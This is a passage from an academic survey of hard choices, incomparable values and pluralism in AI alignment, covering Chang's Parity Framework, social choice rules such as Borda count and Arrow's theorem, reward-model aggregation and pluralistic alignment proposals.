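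The car could instead pick at random at each time step, but it might then waver between two acceptable paths, or pass one cyclist more closely than the next for no reason. A fixed weighting from the permissible range seems better here, as long as people choose it beforehand and know how it distributes the risk.

Spizzirri also objects that a person's answer is only a fact about what she chose, which can't establish what ought to happen. This objection matters less in a hard choice. If A+ and B are both permissible, the person only needs to be entitled to choose between them and doesn't have to discover which is right.

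### Chang's Parity Framework

In her draft paper *Aligning AI with Human Values*, Chang (2025) proposes the Parity Framework, a design that refers hard choices to people.

Chang first proposes changing a system's inputs. She argues that current systems pursue measurable stand-ins for the things people value. Amazon wanted a recruitment algorithm that would find the best candidates, but the algorithm assessed them by how closely they matched successful past hires. Most of those were men, so it marked down applicants who had captained a women's chess club. Chang would instead give the system value judgements, such as that a candidate is productive or loyal, made by people who judge such things reliably.

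Laitinen and Sahlgren agree that descriptive data are a poor guide to value. A tenth car, for example, is worth far less to its owner than the first. But people's judgements of value can be biased too. If the managers who rate candidates share the prejudices of those who made the earlier hires, their ratings will be biased in the same way.

Chang also wants separate algorithms for different kinds of choice. A factory, a university and a hospital look for different qualities in a new employee, so each would have its own hiring algorithm. Experts in the field and philosophers who study value would decide where one kind of choice ends and another begins. This approach suits specialised tools better than general assistants, which would have to work out which algorithm each request needed.

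Current systems can recommend one option, the other, or a coin toss. Chang adds a fourth output, "hard choice". For example, a factory's hiring algorithm might find that Arun is more productive, that Bing is a more creative team member, and that neither is the better hire overall.

1. The algorithm reports that the choice is hard and sends both files to the hiring committee.
2. The committee may commit to productivity, making it something the firm stands for. The algorithm then gives productivity just enough extra importance to rank Arun higher, without changing the rankings it has already delivered, and applies the new setting to later candidates.
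3. Alternatively, the committee may drift, which means choosing Arun for good reasons without taking a stand. The algorithm then notes the decision but continues to treat the pair as a hard choice.

Chang suggests representing each value's importance as an interval, so an ensemble like Wang's could detect hard choices. When she wrote the draft, the philosopher Kit Fine was developing the mathematics and engineers were building early versions, but she expected many difficulties.

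The framework also changes how developers should interpret disagreement. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors count unwanted variation between judges as noise. Chang replies that some of the variation in prison sentences and foster care placements may come from hard cases with several acceptable answers. That seems plausible, but two offenders in the same position could still object to receiving different sentences.

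Chang accepts that waiting for people may make such systems too slow for some uses. She suggests that the systems could skip hard choices with minor effects, and that a field full of important hard choices may be unsuitable for AI. The second suggestion is reasonable for foster care but less convincing for driving, because human drivers face the same hard choices and have no more time to think about them.

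### What a commitment changes

Laitinen and Sahlgren warn that commitments may create new hard choices. Whether they do depends on how the algorithm records them. Suppose Arun is A+, Bing is B, and a later candidate, E, scores 6 on productivity and 3 on creative teamwork.

| How the algorithm responds | Permissible weights on productivity | A+ or B | E or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the commitment | 0.4 to 0.6 | Hard choice | B is better |
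| It narrows the range | 0.5 to 0.6 | A+ is better | B is better |
| It shifts the range | 0.5 to 0.7 | A+ is better | Hard choice |

Narrowing the range of permissible weights can make a hard choice easy, but it can't make an easy choice hard. Shifting the range, which seems closer to what Chang describes, can do either. Narrowing is more cautious because it doesn't permit any weight that was impermissible before, but a firm that has come to care more about productivity may want to shift the range instead.

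Chang insists that the commitment must be real. In her view, the act of committing creates a new reason to hire Arun, so even a perfect prediction that the committee would commit can't replace the commitment itself. If the committee only pretended to commit, the algorithm would rank later candidates by priorities the firm doesn't have. Someone who doubts that commitments create reasons can still agree that prediction isn't enough, since a friend who can predict which career you will choose has no right to choose it for you.

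In Cherwell's *Ruth Chang*, an interview from February 2026, the interviewer objects that a system which forces a ranking would be fine in most cases and go wrong only in hard ones. Chang compares the system to well-meaning parents who choose their child's career, spouse and home. None of these choices has to be bad, but someone who follows them all gives up some agency. The comparison works well for Sartre's student, who is deciding about his own life, but less well for Arun and Bing, because the hiring decision was never theirs to make.

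Wang has several criticisms of Chang and Goodman, directed at Chang's earlier writing on AI.

- **They are vague about the technology.** Chang doesn't say which kind of AI she means, and Goodman discusses only two kinds of machine learning. Neither considers that an advanced language model can describe a choice as hard and explain why.
- **They don't show that machines need to recognise hard choices.** People have long relied on ordinary software that can't.
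- **They define hard choices by an agent's reasons.** Wang thinks no current machine responds to reasons, so this is a poor standard for machines.
- **They offer no constructive proposal.**

The 2025 draft answers the last criticism and weakens the one about reasons, because in the Parity Framework the committee responds to reasons and the machine only has to flag the pair. The comparison with ordinary software is harder to answer. Wang replies in part that AI agents are often more general and less closely supervised than older programs, so failing to recognise a hard choice may do more harm. We would also distrust a person who found the student's choice easy, and may feel the same about a machine that decides for us.

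### Whether robots or their designers can commit

Referral requires a person to be available, and robots often work alone. Laitinen and Sahlgren deny that a robot could make the commitment itself. People who make a promise give themselves a reason to keep it, but a robot that takes one delivery route instead of another doesn't give anyone a new reason to prefer that route.

They also doubt that designers can commit on a robot's behalf. Designers could program it always to choose option P over option R, but it might then have to choose between P and a slightly better version of R. The designers may also lack the authority to make the commitment. Nobody can make a meeting's decision for it in advance, and someone who builds a faulty voting machine exercises power over an election without casting the citizens' votes. Users have more authority over their own affairs, but a delivery robot that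 needed its user's decision would have to stop and phone her.

The point about authority is good when the choice belongs to somebody else. But designers don't have to create new reasons to give a robot a permissible weighting, and the example of P and R shows only that one decision won't settle every later choice. Laitinen and Sahlgren themselves suggest looking more closely at a simpler solution, in which the robot treats both options as good enough and flips a coin.

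### Hard choices in the design itself

Designers face hard choices too. Goodman's example is a hiring algorithm that has to be fair to men and women. Researchers have proposed more than twenty definitions of fairness, and some of them conflict. Suppose 60 of 100 male applicants and 40 of 100 female applicants are qualified. An algorithm that recommends exactly the qualified people treats qualified men and women alike, but it recommends 60% of the men and 40% of the women. Goodman also cites a proof that three other plausible fairness conditions generally can't all hold at once.

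He concludes that the definitions are on a par, so only people can choose one, by committing to it. They can then build it into the system. He suspects that much work on fair algorithms has had little effect because organisations are reluctant to commit. But the conflict between the definitions doesn't show that they are on a par. Two definitions can conflict even when one is clearly better for a particular purpose, just as two Pareto-optimal options can have a clear ranking.

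Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2019), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, want the people a system affects to help settle such questions while developers are building it. They discuss Rekognition, Amazon's facial recognition service. When the American Civil Liberties Union used it to compare photos of members of Congress with arrest photos, it falsely matched some members, 40% of whom were people of colour. Amazon replied that the union had set the confidence threshold too low for such a sensitive task. A higher threshold would produce fewer false matches but miss more true ones, so whoever sets it is weighing one kind of error against the other.

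Dobbe and colleagues would raise these questions at three stages. During design, the developers and the people affected decide what the system may model and which features it may use. If they can't agree, they should still be able to decide not to build it. During training, the team decides how to divide its effort between checking that the system does its job and looking for hidden biases. After deployment, users need to be able to stop using the system or press for changes. Settling conflicts in advance suits driving, where decisions come too fast to consult anyone, but designers can settle only the conflicts they foresee.

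Dobbe and colleagues treat these difficulties as a kind of vagueness. Chang, replying to a later version of their paper, says that if the options were only vaguely related, tossing a coin would be acceptable in itself and democratic discussion would need some other justification. Her argument assumes that people may always settle vagueness arbitrarily. Broome would disagree, since he thinks a lot can depend on a borderline case.

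### Letting a system revise its own objectives

In Wang's terms, an agent resolves a hard choice only if it goes from having no preference to having one through deliberation, without learning anything new. If Sartre's student had thought it over and come to prefer joining, he would have changed what kind of person he was, whereas tossing a coin would only have settled where he went. An agent could get a preference for B over A+ by deleting every member of its ensemble that disagreed, but Wang wouldn't count this as resolving the choice because the agent didn't deliberate. It is unclear how anyone would check that a machine had deliberated in the right sense.

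Some algorithms can already adjust their own reward models to a limited extent, but people still design the adjustment process. Wang claims, based on expert opinion, that no known technology lets a machine change its objectives as people do, and admits that this is hard to prove.

Wang leaves open whether machines should do this, even if they could, but sees several reasons not to let them. Their objectives might drift away from people's, and would be harder to track and explain. Some decisions about other people's lives may also belong to humans, however capable the machine is. But in some cases, referring the choice to a person may be too slow and picking at random may be inappropriate. Wang also suggests that an agent that picks at random is less accountable for the result, so if we ever hold AI agents accountable for hard choices, they will have to resolve them. That argument is weak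 for now, because the people who install a random picker remain responsible for it.

Limited revision looks less dangerous. An agent that could only narrow its range of weights within 0.4 to 0.6 would never choose an option that was worse at every permissible weight. The main risk is that the limits fail, and Wang warns that limited autonomy may be hard to distinguish from full autonomy.

Spizzirri favours going much further, arguing that any fixed specification will become outdated because AI systems change the world it was written for. For example, an assistant might learn to get users' explicit consent, then build such a close relationship with them that they consent to things they would otherwise refuse. In Spizzirri's view, retraining only replaces one fixed target with another, whereas an "open" system would revise both its objectives and its concepts through continual contact with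 people.

An open system would still face hard choices, as Spizzirri acknowledges. It would settle each one in context and stay ready to revise its answer. But this also weights the values, and weights that change from case to case are harder to inspect than fixed ones. Spizzirri accepts that an open system's values might diverge from people's or that someone might manipulate them, but expects people to be able to notice and correct this, as they do in children's moral development. The comparison seems optimistic, because psychologists know what to look for in children from having studied many of them, and nobody has yet raised a machine this way.

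## When the values in conflict belong to different people

Chang's hiring committee found the choice between Arun and Bing hard because each candidate was better in one respect. Its members might also have disagreed with each other, with some firmly preferring Arun and others Bing. Writers on alignment often use "pluralism" for both situations, but either can occur without the other.

Suppose two friends are choosing between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona. If each finds the two cities incomparable, they face a hard choice but don't disagree. If one firmly prefers Lisbon and the other Barcelona, they disagree, but neither finds the choice hard.

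Wang imagines a panel of ethics experts who agree, with full certainty, on which values an AI system should follow and how to combine them. They could still agree that no single set of precise weights is correct, so some options would be incomparable even without disagreement or moral uncertainty. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) conflates incomparability with disagreement. It describes pluralistic alignment as recognising that human values are incommensurable, but then defines it as the ability to represent several conflicting value systems, each of which might rank every option.

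Disagreements and hard choices also have different remedies. Friends who disagree about a holiday can go separately, and each will get the one they prefer. If both find the choice hard, splitting up doesn't help, because each still has to choose. Tossing a coin is fair to people who disagree because it gives each an equal chance of getting their way, but for one person with a hard choice it is only a way of picking.

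As in the earlier example of annotators comparing A+, A and B, an even split in preference data can come from firm disagreement between annotators or from a choice that each of them finds hard. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to tell an indifferent population from one evenly split between strong opposing preferences. Suppose each annotator compares B with A, and later with the slightly better A+. If half of them firmly prefer B and half firmly prefer both versions of A, each person will choose B both times or not at all. If they all find the choice hard and pick at random, about half will switch. B wins about 50% of the votes in each comparison either way, so the two cases can be told apart only by looking at each annotator's pair of choices.

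### No agreed unit for comparing people

A theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 seems to offer a way to pool people's preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) summarises it. Suppose that each person's preferences and the AI system's preferences satisfy the axioms of utility theory, that people share the same beliefs, and that the system prefers one option to another whenever everyone does. Then the system's utility function must be a weighted sum of people's utility functions.

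The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Harsanyi argued separately that they should be equal, because an impartial person would imagine having the same chance of turning out to be anyone. But equal weights are meaningful only if people's utilities are measured in the same unit, and a utility function's unit is arbitrary.

Suppose a library can spend a grant on longer opening hours or on new books. Mia prefers longer hours, so we score them 1 for her and books 0. Tom prefers books, so his scores are the reverse, and each option totals 1. But we could double Tom's scores and they would still describe the same preferences, yet books would then win by 2 to 1. A designer could set everyone's best option at 1 and worst at 0, but this treats a mild wish and a desperate need as equal. If the new books were in large print and Tom couldn't read any others, the options would still tie under this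 rule, which would seem absurd.

Some comparisons between people are easy even without a common unit. In an example from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, a person who refuses to wear a mask would avoid some inconvenience but make someone else severely ill. The illness clearly matters more. They add that any such comparison needs a moral justification, which utility theory can't provide by itself.

Amartya Sen's work allows people's welfare to be partly comparable. Suppose we can say only that one unit of Tom's welfare is worth between half and twice one unit of Mia's. A policy that takes 1 unit from Mia and gives Tom 3 is then an improvement at every rate in that range, while one that takes 1 from Mia and gives Tom 1 cannot be ranked against doing nothing. The range of rates works like the range of weights from 0.4 to 0.6, but it applies to people instead of values.

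Hard choices make people's preferences even more difficult to combine. If Mia can't rank the options herself, no single utility function represents her preferences, so Harsanyi's theorem doesn't apply to her.

### A majority that goes in a circle

Voting avoids the problem of units because it uses only each person's ranking of the options. But with three or more options, majority preferences can contradict each other. Suppose three people are deciding how an assistant should respond when someone asks for its opinion of their weak first novel. The assistant could be frank about the faults, be tactful about them, or discuss the book without giving a verdict.

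| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | Frank | Tactful | No verdict |
| Joel | Tactful | No verdict | Frank |
| Kira | No verdict | Frank | Tactful |

1. Ines and Kira rank the frank answer above the tactful one, so it wins by 2 to 1.
2. Ines and Joel rank the tactful answer above giving no verdict, so it wins by 2 to 1.
3. Joel and Kira rank giving no verdict above the frank answer, so that wins by 2 to 1 as well.

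Each of the three people has a complete and transitive ranking, but the group's majority preferences form a cycle. If they vote on two answers first and then put the winner against the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes decides the result. An assistant that followed the majority could be led to keep switching answers, just as the academic kept swapping contracts.

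A standard reward model would hide this cycle of preferences. Each answer wins two thirds of its comparisons with one rival and one third with the other, so the model gives all three answers the same score and predicts an even split for every pair.

### Choosing a voting rule

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that developers should take their methods from social choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's judgements into one decision. Its best-known result is Arrow's theorem, which concerns rules for combining people's rankings of three or more options. Kenneth Arrow asked for a rule that meets four conditions:

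- It works whatever rankings people have.
- The collective ranking is complete and transitive.
- The collective ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.

He proved that only a dictatorship meets all four, meaning that one person's preferences always become the group's.

Completeness is one of Arrow's conditions, so a group could try to avoid his result by leaving some options unranked. The obvious rule is to rank one option above another only if everyone does. This is Wang's ensemble with people in place of reward models, and it would leave all three answers about the novel unranked. But it also gives every person a veto over every ranking. Vetoes are harmless when the members are permissible weights, which have no interests to protect. Among people, one objector could prevent the group from ranking a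 much safer system above a dangerous one. Conitzer and colleagues conclude from the later literature that the way to avoid dictators, oligarchies and vetoes is to relax the third condition, so that people's views of other options can affect how the group ranks a pair.

Many rules do this, and they can give different results. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, 23 people rank three options, here called X, Y and Z.

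| Number of people | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | X, Y, Z |
| 4 | X, Z, Y |
| 9 | Y, Z, X |
| 4 | Z, X, Y |
| 2 | Z, Y, X |

X beats Y by 12 to 11, Y beats Z by 13 to 10, and Z beats X by 15 to 8, so the majority preferences form a cycle, and three well-known voting rules each produce a different winner.

- **Borda count** gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place. Z wins with 25 points, against 24 for Y and 20 for X.
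- **Instant runoff** removes the option with the fewest first places, which is Z. X then beats Y.
- **Ranked pairs** ignores the narrowest majority, which is X's win over Y. That leaves Y above Z and Z above X, so Y wins.

Developers already use one of these rules, whether or not they chose it. Halpern and colleagues explain that with unlimited comparisons and a separate score for each answer, Bradley-Terry training ranks answers exactly as the Borda count does. If every pair were equally common, this training would put Z first. Borda tends to favour answers that many people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. This may be a good policy for a public chatbot, but it is a decision about how to treat people who disagree, and developers who use this training adopt it without having to defend it.

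Real reward models can do worse because they can't score each answer independently. They calculate scores from an answer's features, using one set of parameters that has to fit every comparison. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that such a model can rank one answer below another even though every annotator prefers it. This violates unanimity, the one requirement that nearly everyone accepts, including people who think many options are incomparable.

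Conitzer and colleagues propose making the rule explicit. In one version, a jury ranks the answers to each prompt, a stated rule combines the rankings, and the developer trains on the result. The system still ranks every answer, but critics can see which rule produced the ranking and argue for another. In another version, the rule selects several answers that together represent people's views, and the system lists them without ranking them.

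Another possibility is to choose by lottery. Halpern and colleagues describe maximal lotteries, which give each option a probability such that no other option, or mixture of options, would beat the lottery on average in a majority vote. Each of the three answers about the novel gets a probability of one third. For the 23 people, the probabilities are about 27% for X, 64% for Y and 9% for Z, which makes the Borda winner, Z, the least likely choice. Nash learning, the game-based alternative to reward models, is meant to find the same lottery. The lottery avoids inventing a collective ranking, but whichever option it picks, a majority would have preferred another.

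### Three ways for a model to reflect disagreement

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways a model itself could be pluralistic.

- **Overton pluralism:** the model presents every reasonable answer. An answer is reasonable if there is some evidence for it, though not conclusive evidence, or if a significant share of the population would agree with it.
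- **Steerable pluralism:** the model answers from whichever perspective someone specifies, such as a culture or a school of thought.
- **Distributional pluralism:** the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

The table shows what each would do with A and B in two populations.

| Form | Everyone finds A and B incomparable and picks at random | Half firmly prefer A and half firmly prefer B |
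|---|---|---|
| Overton | Presents both | Presents both |
| Steerable | Leaves them unranked from everyone's perspective | Ranks A or B higher, depending on whose perspective it takes |
| Distributional | Gives each half the time | Gives each half the time |

Overton pluralism leaves the reasonable answers unranked, which suits a hard choice. But it gives the same treatment to questions on which many people are simply mistaken, and Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge the risk of false balance. They suggest the model could also state how much support each answer has. This would help with factual disputes, but a count of supporters doesn't show whether any of them found the choice hard. An agent also can't present every answer when it has to act, as when a self-driving car must choose how much room to give a cyclist.

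Steerable pluralism gives the choice to whoever selects the perspective. Only this form of pluralism distinguishes the two populations, and only if the model represents each perspective accurately, including its gaps. This is hard to check from the model's answers. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) tested whether models follow the policies of different organisations. In one domain, models reached similar accuracy even though they differed greatly in how well their reasoning followed the policy. A model can therefore give the answer an organisation wants without weighing the considerations the organisation cares about.

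Under distributional pluralism, a model picks among the options in proportion to their popularity instead of ranking them. This is useful for simulating a survey, but it seems a poor way to give advice, since a harmful opinion held by a tenth of the population would appear in a tenth of the answers.

Current training may reduce this kind of pluralism. Sorensen and colleagues compared models before and after alignment training by measuring how far their distribution of answers to multiple-choice questions from international opinion surveys was from the public's. A distance of 0 means the two distributions are identical. For scale, the American and Japanese publics were 0.26 apart.

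| Model | Distance from US public, before | After | Distance from Japanese public, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| GPT-3 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.43 |

Alignment training moved every model further from both publics, though GPT-3 barely changed. On a 120-question personality test, GPT-3's distance from people's answers fell from 0.60 to 0.44, while the other models moved away. The researchers advise caution about GPT-3 because they couldn't confirm that its two versions differed only in alignment training. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures may not describe current ones. Moving away from a population's answers is a fault only if the developer wants the model to match that population, which nobody would want from a customer support system.

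Modular Pluralism combined a base model with several models that each represented a community, and used another model to summarise their answers. The more recent *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains for pluralism directly, using human feedback to get a single small model to present several views. The training still uses a single score, because reinforcement learning has to rank whole responses, but the highest-ranked response can present several answers without ranking them.

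*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, adds that a claim of pluralism is incomplete until it specifies whose judgements count. A model could match the overall distribution of judgements in a country and still misrepresent every region in it. The survey lists sampling, uncertainty and aggregation among the remaining problems.

Some tests of pluralism also assume that people's benefits can be compared. Sorensen and colleagues propose one kind that gives each member of a jury a utility function and combines the utilities with a welfare function. The parameter α determines how much the welfare function favours equality. Suppose A's scores of 9 and 3 are now the benefits to two people, and C gives each of them 5.

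| Welfare function | A | C |
|---|---|---|
| Average (α = 0) | 6 | 5 |
| Geometric mean (α = 1) | 5.2 | 5 |
| Benefit to the worse-off person (α infinite) | 3 | 5 |

Every setting of α ranks every pair of options. Someone has to choose α, and the choice makes sense only if the scores are in a common unit. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that this approach assumes commensurability.

### Principles that people who disagree could accept

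People might find it easier to agree on rules than on a ranking of outcomes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues trace part of this idea to the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argued in 2020 that an AI agent should do what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it. In 2024, Gabriel and Keeling developed an explicitly political version. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues defend a similar position, in which people negotiate standards for each kind of AI system, and the developer must be able to justify those standards to everyone affected.

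One of their examples shows how this differs from adding up preferences. Suppose a developer asks users whether they would enjoy a model that can reproduce copyrighted stories, and most say yes. Adding up the answers favours building it. But copyright holders could reasonably reject a rule that let everyone else use their work for free, so a fair agreement might give them a veto, without anyone having to measure the readers' enjoyment against the writers' loss.

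This approach leaves the choice to a procedure. The principles rule some options out and leave the rest unranked, so people with different values can use the same system for different ends. It is less clear what happens when more than one set of principles would be fair. A school might let its homework assistant explain methods but never give answers, or let it give answers once a pupil has made an attempt. Parents and teachers may have no reasonable grounds for rejecting either rule. They can settle the matter by voting, and the result will be legitimate if they accepted the vote as fair, but it won't show that one rule was better.

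People may also fail to agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest asking what people would agree to if they bargained, which saves time but lets whoever models the bargaining influence the result. They add that people who disagree can often use separate systems, as long as each system has little effect on others. Conitzer and colleagues also consider separate systems, but warn that these may divide people unnecessarily or conflict with each other.

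### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a system serving one person should meet standards that fit its role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general assistant should do what a good assistant would do. They argue that much preference training already works this way. Annotators mostly judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether they would personally like to receive it.

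Their account of a good assistant explicitly covers hard choices. The assistant knows that some options may seem incomparable, and when it helps someone choose between them, it gives the information they need without taking a side or pretending to know which is better. If Sartre's student consulted this assistant, it would explain what joining and staying would each involve and leave the decision to him. This leaves the options unranked and refers the choice to the user, much as Chang's framework refers a hard choice to a committee.

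### Looking for a more comprehensive value

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that conflicts sometimes persist because systems store too little about what people value. A preference ranking can record that one group puts free speech above content moderation and another does the opposite, but not that the first cares about finding the truth and the second about people's safety. Written principles such as "be helpful" record more, but don't specify how one principle relates to another. Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which give values a definite structure and include the reasons behind them.

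When people give reasons for their values, they can sometimes resolve a conflict by finding a third value that explains the other two. For example, when honesty conflicts with tact, both might come from respect for the listener. Respect could mean being frank with a novelist who is about to spend her savings on publishing her book, and tactful with one who writes for pleasure.

Edelman and colleagues describe one method that already uses this idea, Moral Graph Elicitation, which Klingefjord and colleagues developed.

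1. A language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion.
2. It asks what they would pay attention to in choosing a response. Someone who began with "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" might, on reflection, want the girl to be able to consult mentors with more experience of life.
3. Participants judge whether a person would become wiser by following one of these values instead of another in that situation.
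4. An algorithm combines the judgements into a graph and finds the values that the group considers wisest.

In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value didn't win. That is impressive for a question about abortion. But people can accept a procedure as fair without thinking it found the right answer. The study also tested how to collect values, not how to train a model on them. Edelman and colleagues say thick models are still mostly theoretical.

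The graph can leave two values unranked if nobody judges one wiser, but the last step selects winners, so the method still leaves the choice to a procedure. Pooled judgements about wisdom could also form a cycle, as the votes of Ines, Joel and Kira did. And a more comprehensive value may not settle the case. If the novelist is about to spend her savings and is also badly depressed, respect for her might support either answer.

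### Whether norms remove incomparability

Wang objects that norms for a role can also produce incomparable options, and that this blocks the proposal to replace preferences with norms. The first claim is right, since honesty and kindness are both norms for a good assistant and they conflict in the case of the novel. Conitzer and colleagues note that principles can take the place of voters, each ranking a system's possible answers. If Ines, Joel and Kira were three principles that one person accepts, the same cycle would arise without any disagreement between people. Similarly, no complete ranking can satisfy all four of Eckersley's principles of population ethics.

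Wang accepts that designers could avoid hard choices by putting the norms in strict order of priority, but then a tiny gain on the first norm would outweigh any loss on the others. Without a strict order, some conflicts will remain. For example, the rules of the road may require a car to leave a cyclist a minimum distance, but they don't determine how much extra room is worth a few seconds' delay.

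"Blocked" still seems too strong, because Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't claim that norms make every option comparable. A norm can determine what an assistant should do about a hard choice without determining which option is better. Sartre's student faces a hard choice, but the assistant can fairly easily choose between recommending an option and leaving the decision to him. This works less well for the car, because nobody can take over the decision in time.

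The more serious difficulty is that an assistant must be able to recognise hard choices to stay neutral on them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest representing incomplete preferences with vector or interval utilities. This is similar to Wang's ensemble and raises the same question of who sets the range of weights.
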